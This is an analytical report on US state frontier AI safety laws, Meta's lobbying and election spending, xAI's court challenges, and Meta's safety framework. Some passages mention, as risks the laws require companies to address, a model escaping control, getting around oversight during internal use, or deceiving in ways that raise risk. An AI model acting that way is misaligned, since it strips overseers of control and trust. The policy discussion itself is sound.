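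New York's law protects whistleblowers less than California's does. The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, from March 2025, had a section on employees' rights, but legislators dropped it before passing the bill, and the amendment did not restore it. An employee who fears a catastrophe would have to rely on other laws for protection.

### The state of preparations in December 2026

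The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Gilman had been head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Hochul also said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. DIGIT could probably make companies disclose whether they have one, but requiring them to build one would take a new law.

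DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. A spokesperson would not say how the state would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that she had chosen Cristy Phillips to lead it and was still hiring staff.

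The detailed rules are less advanced. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a compliance guide from November 30, cites guidance from the department but no regulation. The guidance gives companies 30 days after each quarter ends to file their summaries on internal use. The first full quarter under the law ends on March 31, 2027, so the first summaries may not arrive until April. DIGIT's own yearly reports begin in 2028.

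New York has also set up a research center at Binghamton University, which will test AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the center had $55 million in donations and capital. The center could rerun a published test on a released model and compare its results with the company's, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) noted that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly, which leaves out unreleased models.

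No developer has yet had to publish a framework or report an incident under the amended RAISE Act, so nothing that Meta or xAI did in 2026 can show how either will comply with it. Even if a company prepared early, it would be hard to tell which law was responsible, because SB 53 already required large frontier developers to do most of the same things.

### Illinois and the case for audits

The March 2025 draft of the RAISE Act also provided for audits, but New York legislators, like California's, removed them before passing the bill. Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits from 2028. The rest of that law, most of which resembles SB 53, takes effect at the start of 2027.

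An audit can establish facts that a reader of the published documents has to take on trust. Suppose a company's framework promises a test for biological risk before every release, and the model card gives a reassuring score. An auditor with access to the company's records could find out whether staff ran the test before the launch or a week after it, and whether they tested the version that customers received. The auditor might also find that they ran the test five times and published the best score, or that the executive who approved the release never saw the result.

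An auditor could use the same records to find an incident that engineers had logged as an ordinary software fault and never reported to the state. Without an audit, officials would probably learn of it only if an employee spoke up.

Audits suit a developer that is skeptical of catastrophic risk, because an auditor can check whether the company ran a test without persuading anyone there that catastrophe is likely. This works only if the developer's framework contains promises worth checking. New York's demand for detail could help, because a company that publishes one framework for all three states would have to make it detailed enough for New York. From 2028, the auditor in Illinois could then check whether the company had followed those details.

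## How Meta lobbied on the two laws

Meta did not publicly oppose SB 53 in 2025, and it praised the law mildly after Newsom signed it. In New York, however, associations with ties to Meta tried to stop the RAISE Act. What Meta itself wanted there is harder to establish, because the associations represent many members and spending figures do not show what lobbyists asked for.

### From open opposition to "a positive step"

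Meta had opposed SB 1047 in its own name. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, one of its policy vice presidents, sent Wiener a five-page letter expressing "significant concerns", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta objected especially to mandatory risk assessments before a model's release. SB 53 avoids much of that objection by letting each company decide which assessments to make.

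Meta lobbied on SB 53 in 2025, as Dataconomy's *New Meta PAC backs candidates opposing strict AI rules* (2025) reported that August, but the Future of Life Institute found no public stance from the company. The Assembly committee's September 11 list of supporters and opponents does not include Meta.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), one of the groups that the Future of Life Institute links to Meta, was more outspoken. With the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, it opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter, the three groups thanked legislators for changing the level of detail that a framework needed. They also wanted companies to be able to redact confidential material without justifying each redaction. They called the quarterly summaries on internal use unnecessary and objected to special whistleblower rules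 for a single industry. The signed law kept all three provisions they objected to.

One of the associations' requests was for the bill to state that developers have no obligations for models that unaffiliated outsiders have substantially modified. Meta had more to gain from this than a company that keeps its models on its own servers, because it had let anyone download and adapt its Llama models. But other developers release open models too, so the request is not proof that Meta wrote it.

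Meta's own comments in September were brief. Before Newsom signed SB 53, spokesperson Jim Cullinan called it "a step" toward balanced regulation (TechCrunch, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*). Another spokesperson, Rachel Holland, would not tell ArcaMax (2025) whether Meta opposed any of the technology bills on Newsom's desk, but complained that many state bills were badly written. After the signing, a third spokesperson, Christopher Sgro, called the law "a positive step" (*Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law*, 2025).

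Meta did not endorse SB 53 while legislators were voting on it, and praised it only after the September amendments had weakened it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* overstates Meta's support when it counts the company among the developers that "got behind" Wiener's effort. Still, Meta had openly attacked SB 1047 a year earlier and did not do the same to SB 53, which is some evidence that it found this version tolerable.

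### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Meta spent its own money on lobbying in New York, while associations made the public arguments. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta opposed the RAISE Act through three affiliated groups: Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA.

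Tech:NYC, which represents Google as well as Meta, urged Hochul to veto the bill, the National Law Review reported. CCIA joined NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and several others in signing R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), which warned that compliance would take resources away from research. The AI Alliance (2025), which promotes open AI development, wrote to legislative leaders on June 10, two days before the bill passed. The Alliance also paid for advertisements against the bill, The Verge reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. Its members also include universities, so not every sentence of its letter can be read as Meta's opinion.

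Other opponents had no evident connection with Meta. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bores said he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some had replied with "very substantive engagement." He complained most about California venture capital groups, which he said had declined to suggest edits and then paid to kill the bill.

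### The arguments and the replies

The AI Alliance's best argument concerned open models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change the model and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot see or stop misuse. The Alliance said a law that made the developer responsible for such misuse would be "a de facto ban on the release of large open source models." Startups would then have to pay for models they could otherwise get for free, or use worse ones.

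This was a serious objection to the June 2025 bill, which barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk. It is much weaker against the final law, because the developer of an open model can describe its tests as easily as any other developer. Testing before release arguably matters more for open models, since a company can repair or withdraw a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

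The Alliance separately objected to the disclosure rules, arguing that the safety plans would create "layers of busy work" without clear standards and would distract developers from the risk work they already did. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener's office described SB 53 as putting into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The added burden on a company keeping those commitments would be small, since it would have little extra to write. The complaint about unclear standards is stronger, but the obvious remedy, precise standards, would restrict developers more.

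Opponents of these laws also argue that governments should regulate the uses of AI instead of the models, because the same model can help a student with homework or screen job applicants, and the danger depends on the use. They say a regulator that knows hiring or medicine can write better rules for its field than one that sets duties based on computing power. The Alliance made part of this case, pointing out that the companies deploying open models control how people use them and that computing power is a bad proxy for risk. Meta had lobbied along similar lines in Europe, where, according to the Future of Life Institute, it opposed strict duties for general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open ones.

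This argument works well for hiring software but badly for catastrophic misuse, because someone who wants to release a pathogen will not obey a rule about permitted uses, and only the developer can test the model before that person gets it. CCIA and its partners came close to conceding this in California when they complained that SB 53 left out small developers with dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small companies could build them. That complaint makes sense only if some models are dangerous enough to need their own rules.

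Meta's vice president of public policy, Brian Rice, made the argument in the company's own name, warning of "a growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" in Quartz's *Meta's next political bet on AI will be at the state level* (2025). Because a developer releases one model for the whole country, it must satisfy the strictest version of each definition and deadline if 50 states choose different ones. A small company may leave some states instead. The associations' letter also objected that New York would become "a de facto national regulator", although most people affected cannot vote there.

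CCIA's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Very few of the bills concern catastrophic risk. At a debate on December 1, 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to a real conflict in some online safety laws, which require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported no comparable conflict between frontier AI laws.

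California's and New York's AI rules became more similar. Hochul's proposed rewrite of the RAISE Act matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Where the two laws still differ, as on the deadline for incident reports, a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. The RAISE Act's sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better but did not expect one soon. Gounardes told Transformer that Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag", and Bores said that "the optimal version is one that exists."

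### Political spending and the Bores race

Meta spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). It spent at least $4.6 million of this on lobbying state officials, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. Anthropic spent a little over $200,000 on lobbying there and OpenAI about $155,000. Meta also gave $1.2 million to nonprofits at the request of California officials, including Newsom, whose spokesperson denied that such gifts influenced any decision.

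These figures do not show how much Meta spent on SB 53, because the legislature considered more than 50 AI bills in that session, as well as bills on social media and children.

The largest item was $20 million for a political committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which Rice leads. Meta created three more committees for state races elsewhere. A Republican strategist and a Democratic consulting firm run the American Technology Excellence Project, which was founded in September 2025 and received $45 million. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* named the other two as Forge the Future Project, for Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, for Democrats. Spending began in Texas, where Meta was building three data centers, and in at least four races for the Illinois legislature. Illinois still adopted its audit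 law that July.

Meta's committees then refunded the company $25 million, more than a third of the money, in July and August 2026, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026), which relied on reporting by the New York Times. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them. Voters' hostility may have been a reason, since Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found AI committees changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties. The California committee spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor.

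These committees are separate from Leading the Future, though people often confuse them. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund that network. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) does not list Meta among its donors. An opposing network, Public First, supports stricter regulation and has received much of its money from Anthropic.

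| Network | Known funders | Money in the 2026 elections | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's four committees | Meta | $65 million committed, $25 million refunded | No overall count of wins in the coverage cited here |
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and others | At least $54 million spent | 41 of 48 congressional candidates elected, two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | More than $63 million spent | 10 of 17 congressional candidates elected |

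NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) gives the counts for the last two networks. These counts are a poor measure of the networks' success because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had little record on AI.

Leading the Future made Bores its first major target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent about $8 million against him through a committee called Think Big, and he lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. His defeat came three months after Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act, so it could not have affected the law's wording, but Leading the Future had begun advertising against him while she was still deciding what to do with the bill.

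Wiener, who wrote SB 53, did better, winning a seat in the House of Representatives in November with Public First's help. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described the elections as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. If state legislators draw the same conclusion, Meta's committees may have done little to protect the company from new state laws.

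### The push for federal preemption

The Future of Life Institute records that Meta argued in 2025 for federal preemption, which could remove the duties set by state laws. Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of that year, more than any other technology company, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). That sum also covered privacy, trade, online safety and other subjects.

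The industry's first attempt to block state AI laws failed on July 1, 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objected that a president has no power to "eliminate" state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported. The order did not itself overturn SB 53, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

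The White House also intervened in Utah, telling the state's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers. The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Its requirements closely resembled SB 53's, so the administration was objecting even to a light disclosure law. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard."

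Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers signed a letter that month against a three-year freeze, fearing that companies would use it to get state protections struck down in court. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later called three years "a lifetime in AI."

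Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It uses the same computing-power threshold as SB 53. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These three areas are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, though the word "new" could be read as leaving existing duties in place.

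On November 19 Trahan published an outline that reversed much of this. Under what she calls "floor preemption", the federal law would override only state laws that protect the public less than it does. New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, could survive a longer federal deadline, although somebody would have to decide what counts as more protective. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

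The elections made broad preemption less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Meta therefore has to plan on state disclosure laws lasting for some time. While preemption looked likely, a skeptical company had reason to spend as little as possible on compliance and wait, because any staff and tests it added might soon have been unnecessary.

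### Disclosure or state power

Most of what Meta said in its own name fits an objection to state power over AI. It called a state disclosure law a positive step once that law was weak, and otherwise complained about a patchwork of state laws. It has also accepted unenforceable safety commitments. Meta made one in Seoul, and in September 2026 Zuckerberg signed Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact under which companies police themselves.

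The opposition to the RAISE Act is weaker evidence of hostility to disclosure than it appears. The AI Alliance and CCIA wrote their letters when the bill still allowed the state to contest a release, and a company could reasonably have opposed that power while accepting the duty to publish safety plans. However, the Alliance also dismissed those plans as useless, and CCIA tried to reduce what SB 53 required companies to disclose. Those objections would apply equally to a federal law. If they reflect Meta's view, its complaint about a patchwork of state laws was only part of its reason for lobbying.

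The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, offered a way to tell these motives apart because it combined federal duties for frontier developers with limits on what states could add. A company that disliked only the patchwork of state laws had good reason to support it. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, but this is weak evidence, since a group can favor a bill without appearing in a press release. Meta's support for SB 53 is also weak evidence, because it came after the legislature had finished its work and the company gave up nothing by offering it.

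## How xAI responded to the bills and sued over other state AI laws

xAI took no known public position on SB 53 or the RAISE Act while legislators were debating them. The Future of Life Institute recorded no public stance from the company on either bill or on federal preemption, and no lobbying filing by xAI on either bill is known. It may have commented privately, since Bores sent early drafts of the RAISE Act to the leading AI companies. Silence on SB 53 was also common, and the institute found no public stance from OpenAI or Meta either. It is more surprising from xAI because Musk had publicly backed the much stricter SB 1047 a year earlier.

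When xAI's parent company, SpaceX, prepared to sell shares to the public in May 2026, it named both laws and the EU AI Act as regulatory risks for xAI in a filing, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). This is weak evidence of hostility to the laws, because companies going public list anything that might cost them money.

xAI has been much less reserved in court. Between December 2025 and July 2026 it sued California over a law on training data, Colorado over a law on discrimination by algorithms, and Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. It has not sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

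### The trade-secret claim against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to build them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must address, including who owns the datasets, roughly how large they are, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since January 2022.

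xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before that date. In the complaint, which Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes, it called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue, because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against it, as PPC Land reported.

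The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026) explains the argument in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Information is generally a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner makes a reasonable effort to keep it secret. The Supreme Court has recognized that trade secrets can be property. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so xAI argued that a law requiring publication takes the owner's property.

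A court would then ask whether xAI, when it developed the information, could reasonably have expected it to stay confidential. The law reaches back to 2022, which helps xAI on this question because a developer that chose its data in 2023 could not have planned for requirements that California enacted in September 2024.

Bernal did not have to settle that question because xAI had not shown that its summary would contain a trade secret. He accepted that datasets could in principle qualify as trade secrets, but he criticized the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (quoted in Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without suing. Sokhansanj argued that if the state accepts those, xAI would probably have to show why its summary would reveal more.

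xAI's own conduct adds to the difficulty, since it published a few general paragraphs about its training data to comply with the law. Even a fuller summary would leave much unsaid. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing might learn the source of a dataset and when the developer collected it, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, but AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. If xAI's paragraphs satisfy the law, the company has complied without losing a secret. If they do not, the state could demand more, and xAI would then have a specific demand to challenge.

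### The compelled-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Whether a law survives a challenge depends largely on how strictly the court reviews it. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest, and few laws survive it. For commercial speech, courts usually apply an intermediate test from the *Central Hudson* case, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

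The easiest test for the state to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The test lets the government require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not unduly burdensome. xAI argued that *Zauderer* should cover only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, as a fallback, only speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warned that such a limit would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and many ordinary rules on finance, health and the environment.

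Bernal treated AB 2013 as a rule about commercial speech because the summaries help people choose between models. Before relying on a model's medical answers, for example, someone might want to know whether the developer had trained it on medical data. xAI argued that California was trying to influence Grok's viewpoints through its training data, but Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this.

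The judge was inclined to think that the summaries met the *Zauderer* standard. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that standard outside cases of misleading advertising, so he applied the intermediate test. Under that test he saw a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would win, and he did not decide whether general summaries are much use to consumers. He also rejected the claim that the law was too vague. xAI had objected that AB 2013 did not define "dataset", but its own complaint used the word throughout without difficulty.

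xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Its May brief, summarized in MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), argued that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had acknowledged was not enough. California replied in July that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Weld (2026), in *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, reported. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supported the state. The institute exists to defend free speech, so its support undercuts the idea that a defender of the First Amendment must side with xAI.

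The judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case at the November 18 hearing, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). Popular AI reported that they had published no decision by November 28. xAI has lost the only ruling so far on its request for an injunction, but no court has issued a final ruling upholding AB 2013.

### Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's SB 24-205 went well beyond disclosure. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when building or using AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), xAI argued that the law would force it to alter Grok's training and answers to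 fit Colorado's views, and to disclose how it reduces bias. xAI also argued that the law was vague, regulated activity outside Colorado, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side and pressed the equal-protection claim. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved a pause that xAI and Colorado had requested. Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that the state would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction. xAI agreed to request that injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopted final rules for the law or any replacement.

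Colorado replaced the law on May 14 with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). xAI got much of what it wanted without a court ruling on its claims. The suit was not the only reason for the change, because a working group convened by the governor had proposed changes three weeks before xAI sued. The case was still open and enforcement still suspended in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

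xAI did worse in Minnesota. It sued on July 27 over the state's ban on AI "nudification", which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, and asked for an emergency order three days before the ban took effect. The judge refused that order and, on September 4, a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the ban. The judge did not discuss whether xAI's free-speech claim was likely to succeed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed.

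### Whether the same arguments would reach SB 53

A trade-secret claim against SB 53 would be weaker than the one Bernal rejected. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and Sokhansanj notes that the state must also leave them out of its own public reports. The law requires transparency reports only for models released after it took effect, so developers know about the duty before release.

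The compelled-speech claim is more serious. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws, SB 261 and SB 253, the second of which Wiener also wrote. The court let the state use SB 253 to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It treated these emissions as facts about the company's own business and applied the intermediate test. It held that SB 261, which requires companies to report the financial risks they face from climate change, was probably unconstitutional.

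Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the difference. A climate-risk report requires a company to make predictions, including about future laws and lawsuits, and value judgments about how it should respond. The court regarded these as opinions on a politically contested subject and applied strict scrutiny. The ruling was preliminary, and National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) describes the panel as divided. Either side could still seek a rehearing, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

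Musk's social network X had already won with a similar argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that required social networks to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that the reports forced companies to give opinions on contested questions.

No court has applied this distinction to SB 53. The table gives an inference about how its duties might divide.

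| SB 53 duty | What the developer has to convey | Fact or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Release date, languages, intended uses | Fact |
| Tests and outside evaluators | Which tests it ran, the scores, and who took part | Mostly fact |
| Incident reports | What happened | Mostly fact, though deciding whether a deception raised the risk takes judgment |
| Thresholds in the framework | How it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe | Both, because the procedure is a fact but the choice of threshold is a judgment |
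| Summaries of catastrophic risk | What it concluded about harm that has not happened | Mostly opinion |
| Following the framework | Nothing | Neither, because this duty governs conduct |

The risk summaries most resemble the climate-risk reports. They concern events that may never happen, and well-informed people such as Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree about them. California could answer that a developer's description of its own product's dangers is closer to a safety warning than to a forecast of climate policy, and that SB 53 does not tell a developer what to conclude about the risk.

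The loose wording that makes SB 53 easy for a skeptical developer to satisfy therefore also makes the law easier to defend in court. The RAISE Act is more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it requires a detailed account of how a company handles each subject. If DIGIT, the new office in New York, used its rulemaking power to demand fuller explanations of why a company considers a risk acceptable, that company would have a stronger First Amendment claim.

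If a court applied strict scrutiny, California could almost certainly show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have more trouble showing that no less restrictive means would work. In the climate case, the court suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. California could respond that outsiders could not easily check the voluntary promises companies had already made in Seoul. Direct regulation would be harder for California to argue against, because a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, like the one in SB 1047, would compel less speech than SB 53 does. California chose disclosure partly because it was gentler on developers, and that choice could count against the law in court.

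### Why xAI has not sued over SB 53

xAI is not known to have explained its choice of targets, so any account of its motives is inference. The cost of complying probably mattered. AB 2013 asks about copyrighted data, and an answer could help rivals or people suing over the use of their work. Colorado's first law threatened to affect what Grok says, which Musk cares about a great deal. SB 53 mainly required a framework, which xAI had already promised in Seoul.

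A suit would also have been awkward for Musk, because xAI would have had to argue that catastrophic risk is too contested for the state to make companies discuss it, while he was telling the public that AI might kill everyone. A company can legally object to being made to say something it agrees with, but the argument would come more naturally from Zuckerberg.

Ben Rashkovich is a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which supports California in the appeal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* quotes him as saying that one could "plausibly say xAI doesn't want government disclosure requirements for AI, period". Rashkovich is an opponent, and the fact that xAI has not challenged SB 53 is some evidence against his reading. But xAI may not need a second case. Transformer reported that a broad ruling for the company on AB 2013 could also undermine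 SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Rashkovich expects California to win.

Waiting makes it harder for xAI to challenge SB 53 later. Newsom signed the law in September 2025, so a request for an emergency order would face the same objection about delay that defeated xAI in Minnesota. Delay does not always prevent a challenge, since xAI sued over AB 2013 fifteen months after its enactment and Bernal still considered its claims. xAI could also bring an ordinary suit, or raise the First Amendment as a defense if California tried to fine it. In the meantime, it has to comply with SB 53.

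## What Meta has published since SB 53 took effect

At the start of 2026, Meta's framework was the one it had written to keep its Seoul promise. In April it published a much longer one alongside Muse Spark, its first new language model in a year, and it has since issued safety reports on several later models. Much of the new material matches a duty in SB 53, sometimes almost word for word.

### January to April 2026

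When SB 53 took effect, Meta's published framework was still the one from February 3, 2025. The change log in version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, lists nothing between that date and April 7, 2026. The earlier version (Meta, 2025) covered two kinds of catastrophe, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. It set thresholds and described safeguards and a review before release. It did not include a plan for responding to incidents, a schedule for revisions, or anything on a model getting around the company's oversight during internal use, all of which SB 53 requires a framework to address.

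If the law covered Meta from January 1, its framework probably fell short for more than three months. Coverage depends on how much computing power was used to train Muse Spark. Williams (2026) reported in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that Meta had finished the initial training of its new model, codenamed Avocado, by the end of December 2025. If that training used enough computing power, SB 53 applied to Meta as soon as it took effect.

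Meta's later documents do not settle the matter. Version 2 treats a model as frontier AI if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, or if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models in a catastrophic risk area. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* relied on the second criterion, calling Muse Spark likely to exceed the company's existing models.

Before the public release, Meta also gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users. These trials almost certainly began while the 2025 framework was still in force, and that framework had no rules for them. If SB 53 covered the model, the trials may have counted as deployment and required a separate transparency report. Meta could answer that it was still testing an unfinished model. It assessed the risks before the trials and turned on its chemical and biological safeguards.

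### What version 2 added

Version 2 never mentions SB 53, but Meta evidently knew the statute when writing it. The document counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 operations, as the law does, and Meta promises in it to explain redactions as far as it safely can. New York's amended RAISE Act, which Hochul signed eleven days before the date of version 2, contains similar rules, so Meta could have written those passages with either law in mind. The passage on staff complaints points more clearly to SB 53, because it uses the phrase "specific and substantial danger" from that law's whistleblower rules, which have no counterpart in New York's law.

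| New in version 2 | Nearest duty in SB 53 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control as a third risk area | Assess catastrophic risk, including a model escaping control or getting around oversight | Matches the law |
| Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk responsible for decisions | Describe internal governance | Goes further by naming the posts |
| Preparedness report for each frontier release | Transparency report before or at release | Promises more detail but sets a looser deadline |
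| Reports on internal-use risk to "relevant authorities" | Summary to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | Names no recipient or schedule |
| Published model spec, a description of how Meta intends its models to behave | None | Exceeds the law |
| Protocol for staff complaints | Anonymous channel with monthly updates | Covers all employees but promises only "regular" updates |
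| Incident response program | Describe the response to critical safety incidents and report them within 15 days | Gives no deadline |
| Review at least every twelve months, with reasons for changes | Yearly review, with reasons for material changes within 30 days | Matches, except that Meta promises only a "timely" update |

If SB 53 covers Meta, the company must still meet the law's deadlines. The looser deadlines in Meta's own framework reduce its legal exposure, because a late report would breach SB 53 but not the framework.

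In April, Meta wrote that it already had a whistleblower policy and was "developing further protocols" for complaints about catastrophic risk and breaches of the framework. SB 53 had required large frontier developers to run an anonymous reporting channel since January 1, though Meta's existing policy may have satisfied that requirement. Under the planned protocol, every report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Unlike SB 53, Meta's text makes no exception for complaints about the people who would receive them.

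Meta gives little attention to two subjects that SB 53 covers. It lists nuclear and radiological weapons as an emerging area and sets no threshold for them, arguing that the materials are much harder to obtain than the expertise. That argument is sensible and probably satisfies the law's loose wording. Meta also refers to best practices and evolving standards but doesn't name any national or international standard that it follows.

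### How the thresholds work

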